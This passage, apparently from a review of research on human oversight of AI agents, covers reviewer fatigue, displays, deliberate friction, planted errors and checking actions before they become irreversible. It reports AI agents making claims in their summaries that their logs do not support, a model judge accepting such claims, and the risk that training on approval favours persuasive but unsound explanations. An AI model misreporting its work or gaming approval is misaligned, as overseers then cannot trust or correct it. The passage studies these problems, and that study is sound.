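One argument is that better displays help reviewers but can't fix their tiredness or lack of expertise. The experiments with HANSEL and those by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support the conclusion that displays aren't enough, since the displays in both made checking faster without clearly making it more accurate.

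The evidence for skill loss is weaker than the evidence for declining attention. None of the display experiments lasted long enough to test for skill loss, and the two colonoscopy studies disagreed about it. The evidence for declining attention includes the testers who stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session. The two problems need different remedies, because a break can restore attention but people can only maintain a skill by practicing it.

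In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised people's confidence and their agreement with wrong answers. Training on approval would therefore favour explanations whether or not they were sound. This could start the feedback loop, though no study here tests it directly.

Deliberate friction has the most direct support of the proposals, although it didn't improve overall accuracy in the meal experiment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures. Ghosh and colleagues' result is a reason to be cautious about simply adding more questions, but it isn't evidence against combining questions with breaks or practice.

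Mitchell and colleagues also suggest auditing agents' summaries against their logs, but this may be hard to automate. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported claims in agents' reports, it agreed with a human on 55 of 99 claims. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the human rejected.

Planting errors in an agent's work is promising because it directly measures how often reviewers miss mistakes. It might also keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. But the employer has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the work, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance.

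### Checking afterwards protects only what can still be undone

When an agent searches for rentals, a wrong address does little harm if a display lets the user check it before contacting the landlord. If the agent has already paid a deposit, the same display can only show how the user lost the money. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) points out that agents work quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone looks. The paper describes monitoring and steering an agent while it works, as well as auditing it afterwards.

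Users can undo some actions only for a limited time. They can recover a deleted email until the program empties the bin, or cancel an order until the shop sends it. They have to check the agent's work before then, so the display should list the actions with the nearest deadlines first. Other people may also act on a mistake before the user finds it.

Designers can let people check more of an agent's work by delaying its effects. An agent can save a message as a draft, put items in a basket without paying, or keep changed files separate from the originals, as YoloFS does. When an effect can't be delayed or reversed, the user's only protection is to check the action before the agent takes it.

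Such checks might not interrupt users often. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions, 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%), or about one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. The number of actions that need approval could be higher, because the pattern didn't cover messages or payments, or lower, because some of the deleted folders probably contained only temporary files.
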